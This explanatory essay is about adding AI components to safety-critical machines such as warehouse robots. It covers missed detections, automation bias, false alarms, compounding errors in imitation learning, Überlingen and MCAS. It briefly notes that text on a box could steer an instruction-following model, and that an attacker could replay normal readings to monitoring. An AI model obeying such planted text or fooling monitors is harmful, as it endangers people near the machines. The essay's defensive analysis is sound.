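Suppose technicians inspect the warehouse robots every week and find 95 of every 100 worn brakes in time. The company then adds a read-only model that estimates brake wear and would find 90 of the same 100. If the misses are independent, using both methods leaves about one worn brake in 200 undetected. But if the technicians stop inspecting because the model's log shows no problems, ten in 100 go undetected, twice as many as before the company installed the model.

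CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. However, its fictional assessment of a maintenance model for a generator lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. The model is meant to detect failures 30 days ahead, and a failure it overlooks could be far more expensive, and possibly dangerous.

To find such misses, engineers can stage events whose correct result they know. For example, a colleague can walk down an aisle at a recorded time, and the engineer can check whether that person appears in the camera model's log. The log must distinguish "nobody there" from "no data", or a week with a broken camera will look like a week with empty aisles. For equipment, CISA suggests comparing the model's output with other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what operators can see and hear. That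 evidence should come from a separate feed. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) explains that an attacker can replay normal readings to the monitoring system while the controllers use different values.

### Outputs that gain influence

The hardest problem to notice is that other people start using the component's output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls programs that silently use a model's predictions "undeclared consumers". The predictions may be in a file or log that anyone can read, and engineers with a deadline tend to use whatever signal is most convenient. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) still lists undeclared consumers and feedback loops among the systemic risks it identifies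 from a review of 60 studies.

Modern industrial software makes it easy to add another system that uses the data. *Analytics for the Optimization of the Soybean Oil Purification Process* (2026) describes analytics whose results go to the people controlling a plant. The designers note that a server could also offer the results to other systems, which would subscribe as needed. Unless the server restricts access, the analytics team may never learn which systems have subscribed. NOA also leaves much of this undefined, because it specifies how data leave the control system but, according to *CRACI* (2025), gives no concrete architecture for the software that uses them.

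A data diode doesn't stop a read-only component from indirectly affecting the robot. If the warehouse robot's people counts are used to make the nightly route map, they can change its routes without any data passing backwards through the diode, because the map reaches the robot through its normal fleet-management connection.

Improving a read-only model can create a hazard when other software relies on its output. Suppose the old camera model counted most people twice, and the engineer who wrote the route software chose a threshold that worked with those counts, letting the robot drive at full speed in any aisle with fewer than 20 logged people an hour. An aisle with 15 people an hour used to be logged as 30, so the robot drove slowly there. After an update fixes the double counting, the aisle is logged as 15 and the robot drives through at full speed. The camera team would see only that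 its model had become more accurate.

The component's output can also distort the data it reads. If people leave an aisle when the robot arrives, the aisles the robot uses most will look quiet, and the route software will send it there more often. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. They note that these loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually.

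CISA recommends an inventory of all AI components and the other components that rely on them. Engineers can check the inventory against the log server's access records, which show every account that has read the people counts. The records won't show someone who received a copy in a spreadsheet. Engineers can find those users by withholding the counts while the robot is restricted to low speed, and seeing which programs fail and who complains. The test has to last longer than the longest interval at which anyone might use the data, since a program that imports the counts once a month will run normally for weeks without them.

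## What can go wrong when the component advises a person?

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* and found that AI's most common role in these industries is helping people make decisions. An advisory component affects the machine only through a person, so that person is the safeguard. Giving them an "accept" button isn't enough, because they can only protect against bad advice if they have time to think, information that doesn't come from the component, the skill to judge the advice and the freedom to refuse it.

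The supervisor in the warehouse could lack any of these. If ten robots each make one suggestion a minute, the supervisor has six seconds for each suggestion and no time for other work. If the tablet shows only the camera model's boxes, the supervisor can't notice a person the model missed without the raw image or a view of the aisle. A supervisor who has never driven the robot may not know that it brakes badly on the ramp in the suggested aisle. If the company counts every rejected suggestion as lost productivity, rejections will probably become rare.

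People have the most time to consider advice when the process is slow, as in data-centre cooling, where Google's AI at first only advised the operators. In emergencies, advice can arrive after the decision. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some displays included a recommendation, which appeared after the case description ended. In 134 of the 408 decisions made with these displays, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

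Some of the same clinicians feared that overruling the system could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Smaller obstacles matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a suggestion on the supervisor's tablet should therefore take no more taps than accepting it.

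### Automation bias

People may not check advice even when they have the time and freedom to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which this bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, for example by sending the robot into an aisle where someone is kneeling behind a pallet. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example when technicians stop inspecting brakes because the log shows no warnings.

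Training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

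These scores cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points in those three. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the physicians didn't get rather than harm from the wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues came closer to isolating the harm by comparing each radiologist's ratings when the advice was correct and when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

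Both experiments planted far more errors than a good product would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm in a trial with a real model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings of lung tissue, and in 12 of those (0.2% of all assisted readings) a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error. The model's help improved more readings than it made worse.

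However, advice can cause more mistakes than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, while in 29 the advice corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

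Whether a study finds automation bias depends partly on its participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work.

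The trauma clinicians fit this pattern. A quarter of the recommendations they were shown were wrong, but they switched to the wrong answer in only two of the 71 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared in time. The full display combined a summary of the patient's data with a recommendation. With it, the clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI support. Mastrianni and colleagues did not find that accuracy depended on whether the recommendation was correct, so some of the benefit may have come from the summary, or from being prompted to stop and reconsider.

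With results this far apart, a company can't apply a published error rate to its own supervisors. It can measure their error rate by putting known wrong suggestions into a simulator session and counting how many they accept. The share of suggestions that are wrong should be close to the share in real operation, because people who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a month.

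### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Explaining the advice gives the person something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. But average accuracy is a poor guide for a robot, because overlooking a person does far more harm than making an unnecessary detour.

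The physicians in this study kept their accuracy even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. But explanations don't reliably offset the harm of bad advice for professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Confidence scores also have a mixed record. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions using an imperfect aid. Half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The students who saw these scores followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores didn't improve safety.

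One possible reason is that the scores covered a narrow range, which hid large differences in reliability. The aid showed 65–69% confidence on the hardest problems, where its advice was wrong about 41% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. If the camera model's scores have the same defect, the tablet should show how often suggestions with a given score have been right.

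In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. These students followed its correct but rule-breaking advice 61% of the time, up from 48% in an earlier study, and its wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. Both changes were improvements, but the explanation may not account for all of the difference, because the aid's algorithm also changed between the studies.

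A rating from outside the advising model looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

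In the skin study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A tablet could therefore prompt the supervisor to choose an aisle before it shows the suggestion. However, Mastrianni and colleagues cite evidence that such delays can make people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice, and that people find the systems less useful.

Some designs help a person prepare for a decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a tool that helps pilots choose another airport in an emergency. One version marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but gave no recommendations. With this version, the 32 professional pilots thought more about factors beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when the markings were combined with recommendations. A warehouse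 tablet could likewise show blocked and crowded aisles all day, so the supervisor already knows the situation when a suggestion arrives.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who can judge the component's advice today may lose that ability over time. People who leave a task to a machine practise it less and may become worse at doing it unaided, and they need that same skill to recognise a bad suggestion. Automation can also change where people look and make them cross-check information less often, according to research cited in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*.

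This weakens human approval without changing the button, the screen or the procedure. The acceptance rate may rise, and a manager could mistake that for an improvement in the model.

According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, FAA guidance emphasises that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills and continually check whether automated outputs are reasonable. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that eye specialists in London and safety experts at Lufthansa have proposed a similar rule for medicine, with a minimum amount of practice without AI. In the warehouse, supervisors could work one shift a month with the suggestions switched off. The company could then compare their unaided decisions over time and would notice a decline before it had to rely on those decisions.

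### When most warnings are false

People can also trust a component too little, and an accurate model can give them good reason to. Suppose a learned model listens to the gearbox in the warehouse robot's arm and warns a technician when it detects a fault. Faults are present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The model detects 95% of them and gives a false alarm in 2% of checks on healthy gearboxes. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

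| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gearbox | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy gearbox | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings, about 4.5%, are real. The technician opens 21 healthy gearboxes for every faulty one. The model's error rates are low, but healthy gearboxes are so much more common that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of faulty ones it catches.

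After a few weeks of false alarms, a sensible technician will start to ignore warnings. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied this effect in 68 people who monitored simulated drones using a collision warning aid. They distinguished compliance (acting when the aid gives a warning) from reliance (assuming there is no hazard when it doesn't). People complied less with an aid that tended to give false alarms and relied less on one that tended to miss hazards. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts.

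If the technician in the example acts on only half of the warnings, chosen more or less at random, the company finds about 47 of the 100 faults. An evaluation of the model alone would not reveal this problem, because the model still detects 95% of the faults. A technician could reasonably doubt the warnings but trust the model when it gives none, since only 5 of the 97,907 checks without a warning miss a fault, about 1 in 20,000.

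A second test can make the warnings more credible. If a vibration sensor with the same error rates checks each gearbox that triggers a warning, and its errors are independent of the first model's, about 69% of the confirmed warnings are correct. Requiring both tests to agree lowers the share of faults detected from 95% to about 90%. Checking only the gearboxes most likely to fail also makes warnings more credible. If faults are present in 1 of 100 checks on old gearboxes, about 32% of the warnings there are correct. A warning with a 1 in 22 chance of being right is better worded as "inspect at the end of the shift" than as "gearbox failure".

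### A correct diagnosis with a dangerous recommendation

A model can detect a fault correctly and still give bad advice. Suppose the gearbox is failing and the model recommends cutting the arm's power at once, which could make the arm drop a crate it is holding. It would be safer to lower the crate first and keep people away. The model can detect the fault from the sound of the gearbox alone, but to recommend an action it also needs information about what the arm is holding, who is nearby and what happens when the power goes off.

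ADMITBench, whose authority configurations separate general advice from specific proposals, scores the diagnosis and the action separately. Misra and colleagues call an action admissible if the evidence supports it, the component has the authority to propose it, the plant's procedures allow it and its predicted consequences are acceptable. There are four possible combinations:

| | Inadmissible action | Admissible action |
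|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Hidden action failure | Desired recovery |
| Incomplete or wrong diagnosis | Full failure | Safe containment |

Bad advice that follows a correct diagnosis is especially dangerous when a person has to approve it, because a technician who confirms the diagnosis may accept the advice without checking it. In an example from Misra and colleagues, a model correctly identifies that a chemical reactor has lost cooling, but its advice may still rely on a suspect flow measurement, break a procedure or come after the reactor has crossed a safety boundary.

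In the opposite case, safe containment, the model doesn't identify the problem but recommends a sensible action. Advice to hold, verify a reading or refer the problem to someone else can pass the benchmark when the evidence is poor. A test that rewarded only correct diagnoses would penalise this caution and could favour models that guess.

The benchmark also prevents a good explanation from compensating for a dangerous action. A proposal receives an overall score only if it passes all five checks, which cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the permission to act and the physical consequences. Misra and colleagues give no results for any model and leave measuring the gap between diagnosis and action to future work, so it is not yet clear how common hidden failures are. They also say the effects on operators require separate studies.

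### Conflicting advice at Überlingen

A person may also receive contradictory advice from two sources. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and is not a learned system. It is advisory because the pilots do the flying.

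The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was alone and handling two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

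TCAS had given the two crews compatible advice that would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both had followed it. But the Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between TCAS and a controller with authority over the airspace, and no clear rule about which took priority. The German investigators found that the regulations and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

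The same conflict could arise in a warehouse if the tablet advised a supervisor to send the robot left while a colleague on the radio said to send it right. The company needs to decide in advance which source takes priority in each situation and train everyone on that rule. It also helps if each source receives the other's advice. The controller in Zurich received no automatic notice of the TCAS advice, so he could not correct his own instruction.

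### Missing safeguards in patient monitoring

Designers may document fewer safeguards for an advisory system because a person makes the final decision. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) offers some evidence of this. It reviews 93 remote patient monitoring systems for governance mechanisms such as human oversight, a way to override the system and records for auditing.

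They sorted the systems into levels A0 to A3. At A1, the system analyses data, gives alerts or makes recommendations, and people keep the authority to act on them. This A1 is unrelated to the A1 in ADMITBench or ISO/IEC TR 5469. A1 here is close to the advisory level, but A2 also includes some advisory systems, which prepare a specific action for a person to authorise.

| Level | Role of the system | No identifiable governance mechanism, or too little information |
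|---|---|---|
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends | 20 of 67 (29.9%) |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action that needs human authorisation or supervision | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| A3 | Acts within set rules without immediate confirmation | 2 of 8 (25.0%) |

The gap was largest at A1, in both number and share. Ragusa and colleagues caution that the gap shows what the papers failed to report and does not prove that the safeguards were absent. The difference in share between A1 and A2 is also fragile, because three more undocumented systems at A2 would have nearly eliminated it.

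The finding at A1 still matters in practice, because only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained real-world use, and all four were at A1. A hospital that wants to buy such a system may be unable to tell from the published paper who receives an alert at night, how quickly they must respond, or whether anyone records the alerts that staff dismiss.

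## What changes when the component can issue commands?

Suppose the camera model has suggested detours on the supervisor's tablet for a year, and the supervisor has accepted 98% of them. A manager asks why anyone still has to approve them. The company could hand over control in stages, but an engineer removes the approval step in one afternoon, and the suggestions then go straight to the planner.

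The model's error rate is the same as it was the day before it could issue commands. The supervisor had accepted 98% of its suggestions, but that is weaker evidence for the change than it looks, because the supervisor was most useful in the other 2% of cases, and nobody recorded what those suggestions would have done. The supervisor also applied knowledge the model never had, such as which floor the cleaners had just washed. Someone now has to turn that knowledge into speed limits and forbidden zones.

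### Errors act before anyone sees them

The model also produces far more outputs when it issues commands. It might make 20 suggestions an hour when advising, but 36,000 outputs an hour when sending commands ten times a second. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, that is about one error every 50 hours when advising and 36 errors an hour when commanding.

Most of those 36 errors may be harmless flickers in which a box disappears for a single image, but errors tend to cluster because consecutive images look alike. At the same 99.9% accuracy, the model could instead miss one person in dark clothing for 36 images in a row. The robot would then drive for 3.6 seconds without detecting that person, covering 5.4 metres at top speed.

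A supervisor watching the robot can't correct most of these errors in time. An alert person might need one second to react, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time. The warehouse robot's base travels 1.5 metres in the same second and needs another 0.71 metres to stop, so the supervisor's stop button can't prevent it from hitting a person standing two metres in front of it. The button still helps with slower errors, such as a robot heading for the wrong aisle.

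False detections also become more dangerous. Engineers often tune an advisory model to make suggestions early, because a needless one takes only a moment of the supervisor's attention. With the same settings, a command-capable model brakes or swerves at every false detection, possibly into someone else's path.

### Late, stale and conflicting commands

A late command still moves the robot, whereas late advice is usually just useless, as it was for the trauma clinicians who had already answered. If the model takes half a second to process an image while the robot and a person approach each other, both at 1.5 m/s, the gap between them will be 1.5 metres smaller than it was in the image by the time the model issues its command.

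Engineers can limit how long a robot acts on an old image by attaching to each command the time the camera captured the image it is based on. The motor controller then rejects commands that are too old and brakes if no fresh one arrives. The timestamp has to record the moment of capture, because if the camera freezes and the software stamps the same old image with the current time, every command looks fresh. The robot also keeps moving while the controller waits for a fresh command, so the wait adds to the stopping distance.

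Duplicate messages are another new hazard. A supervisor who sees the same suggestion twice ignores the second copy, but an arm that receives "move forward 5 cm" twice moves 10 cm. A command such as "move to the 40 cm mark" is safer because repeating it changes nothing.

Conflicts also become harder to notice. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen knew that they had two contradictory instructions. If a robot's camera model commands a left turn around a pallet and its route software commands a right turn, a motor controller may execute whichever command arrived last. Averaging the two commands would send the robot straight into the pallet. The robot therefore needs a rule that only one component commands each actuator at a time, with an explicit handover between components.

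### A path to the actuators for attackers

An attacker who took over the advisory model could mislead the supervisor, who might become suspicious. Once the model can issue commands, that attacker can drive the robot as fast and as far as the model's permissions allow. If the company protected the robot with a data diode, it must now bypass the diode or add a return path, because commands have to travel back to the wheels.

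The attacker can now also influence the wheels indirectly, through the training images, the update server or the supplier's maintenance account, because all three affect what the model outputs. The company may have let its data team update the model every week without review, which was reasonable when a person checked every suggestion. If the model also follows written instructions, text on a box in front of the camera may be enough to affect it.

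### Why tests on recorded data stop predicting behaviour

An advisory component is fairly easy to test on recordings. Engineers play back old video and compare the component's output with the correct answers. The output can't change the next image, because the camera has already captured it.

Once the model steers, its output affects what the camera captures next. If it estimates that a shelf on the left is 5 cm farther left than it is, the robot drives 5 cm too close to the shelf. The next image shows the aisle from an unfamiliar position, where the model may make a bigger error.

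Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for imitation learning, in which engineers record what an expert did in each situation and train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to do the same. Ordinary training methods assume that the test situations come from the same source as the training situations. A policy in control breaks that assumption because its own actions affect which situations it faces.

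*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the policy's error in situations the expert encountered from its error along the path the policy itself takes, and only the first can be measured from a recording.

### How errors compound

Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, so a completely failed task has a total penalty of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier result that the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

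If a policy matches the expert on 99.9% of steps (ε = 0.001) in a task of 1,000 steps (T = 1,000), the bound is εT² = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. This is the highest cost the task can have, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome for a task this long.

This can happen because ε is an average over all the steps. A policy that always fumbles the first grasp but would get the other 999 recorded steps right scores 99.9% on the recordings. It still never completes the task, because it never reaches the situations in those other steps.

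In a less extreme case, the mistakes are spread evenly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. If a policy runs for T steps and has probability ε of making a mistake at each one, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps, counting step t. Summing the probability times the loss over every t gives an expected loss of about εT²/2 steps while εT is small.

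With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the sum is about 368 lost steps. The policy has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake, and in the other runs it loses more than half of the task on average. The table compares this with a policy that recovers immediately and so loses one step per mistake.

| Assumption about mistakes, with ε = 0.001 | Expected cost over 100 steps | Expected cost over 1,000 steps |
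|---|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| The policy is lost after its first mistake | 4.9 | 368 |
| Worst case, εT² | 10 | 1,000 |

When a task is ten times as long, a policy that recovers from its mistakes accumulates ten times as much error, but one that does not recover accumulates about 75 times as much. A successful ten-second demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a policy can complete a two-minute task.

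Real machines usually fall between these cases. Ross and colleagues describe an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the previous one and a second error can cancel the first. The formula for that example gives about 284 mistakes for the same ε and T.

The ability to recover matters more than a slightly lower ε. Ross and colleagues show that if a single mistake adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task, the extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 5, this bound is 5 instead of 1,000. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, so the policy needs training in those situations.

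Their method, DAgger, provides that training in rounds. The current policy runs, the expert labels every situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the engineers add these examples to the data and retrain the policy. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no physical damage. On a warehouse robot, finding the policy's mistakes requires letting it drive while it is still imperfect, which is a good reason to do this in simulation or at low speed first.

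DAgger has limits even in theory. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reports that methods that can query the expert during training do no better than plain copying in the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that an earlier training method similarly loses its advantage when u is as large as the number of steps in the task. This can happen when a mistake can't be undone, such as when the arm drops a crate of glassware.

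### When actions are continuous

All these calculations count each step as right or wrong. That suits a choice between two aisles, but wheel speeds and joint angles are continuous. If the expert drives at 0.732 m/s and the policy at 0.731 m/s, the step counts as a mistake even though the policy has copied the expert almost perfectly.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the older analysis fails when actions are continuous. With more data, a policy can come ever closer to the expert's actions on average and still not match them exactly. In the paper's example, the expected share of mismatches, ε, stays at 1, so the older bound is useless.

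They therefore measure the size of the errors instead of counting them. Their main result concerns "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, ignore the past and, if they add random noise, add the same kind in every state. For some tasks, the error of any such policy in operation is at least on the order of 1.05^H times the training error that a good method can achieve, where H is the number of steps (T above), up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is.

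A quantity that grows by 5% per step doubles about every 14 steps. Leaving aside constant factors and the cap, an error of 0.001 units grows to about 0.13 units after 100 steps and to one unit after 142. If a robot chooses ten actions a second, the error reaches one unit in about 14 seconds.

The result holds even for stable machines, in which the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The proof uses two machines that the demonstrations do not contain enough data to tell apart. Each has an expert whose corrections keep that machine stable but would destabilise the other, so a policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would not be copying the expert.

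Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a machine of this kind. Sending it no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy. The theorem shows that a stable machine and a low training error are not enough evidence that a policy is safe to connect. The simulated system was deliberately difficult, though, and the theorem does not show that an ordinary robot arm will behave this way.

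Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations limit how much errors compound, so it may help to have the operator start some runs from awkward positions. More complex policies can also avoid the problem. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain copying and improved further when it executed several actions at a time. But if the machine may be unstable, as a balancing robot is without active control, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

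### Vision-language-action models as commanders

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the crate on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. It combines the analysis and the command in one network, so there may be no intermediate list of detected people to inspect.

Helix, which the company Figure introduced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, has two parts. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network uses that interpretation to output targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, and no person approves them individually. Conventional control software then turns these targets into motor movements, and engineers can enforce joint and speed limits in that software. But a controller that only follows targets will also carry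 out dangerous ones.

Most such models also act on old information by design. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that virtually all leading robot policies use action chunking. The model predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model receives a new observation.

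Lazzati and colleagues investigated why ignoring new images helps, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what had been visible ten steps earlier, which is consistent with people's delayed reactions. Policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking or better. The same was true of a version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, adapted to these tasks.

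Lazzati and colleagues conclude that old observations reduce compounding error and that a chunking model also behaves like a group of slightly different policies, which makes it more robust. They matched chunking in all their simulated and real-world settings by running the same model with random delays.

These success rates on manipulation tasks don't measure how quickly a robot reacts when someone reaches into its workspace. If an arm moving at 1 m/s executes 20 actions at 20 per second, it can travel a metre without using a new image. Executing only the first five actions before using a new image reduces that to 25 cm, but may lose some of the benefit of chunking. A robot with a better average success rate can therefore respond more slowly to a hand in its way.

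A component other than the model should use fresh measurements while a chunk runs. In the robot that Lou and colleagues built, the executor does this when it checks each proposed motion. A separate safety gate can do it for any model and any chunk length.

### MCAS

MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional software, not a learned system, but it is the best-documented case of designers giving an automatic function more authority without fully reconsidering what it depended on.

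The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual conditions, such as near a stall. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the authority of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, grew. The first version could act only in unusually hard manoeuvres at higher speeds and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near low-speed stalls, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds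 and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

The reason for the increase was that control surfaces have less effect at low speed and must move farther to achieve the same result. But a wrong command could now do more damage, in a part of the flight where pilots have less height to recover. An international review found that the certification plans and some safety documents did not describe the expansion. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the change many times and that FAA staff had observed the new version in test flights.

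The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched between them from flight to flight. These sensors sit outside on the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

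On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, one bad sensor had both advisory and commanding effects. It set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the speed and altitude displays. Pilots can decide that a warning is false. But once the crew retracted the flaps, the same reading also activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down without their approval.

Repetition made this much worse, because MCAS could act again each time the pilots tried to trim the nose back up. In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot had found that MCAS was counteracting his trim inputs. One engineer replied that this was not a safety issue, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the Lion Air crash and four times before the Ethiopian Airlines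 crash in March 2019. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that if the pilot did not respond to two activations, the column became too heavy to move.

Boeing relied on the pilots to stop a faulty activation, assuming they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. The international review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind such reaction times. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. This result appeared six times in Boeing's internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone passed it on to the FAA.

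The real crews had a harder task than the test pilots because the failed sensor produced several warnings at once, which Boeing's simulator tests had not included. Most of the pilots had also never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign.

Inside Boeing, too, not everyone who needed to know the extent of MCAS's authority knew it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic. A one-page statement of what MCAS could do, how often and based on what sensor data would have given him all three facts.

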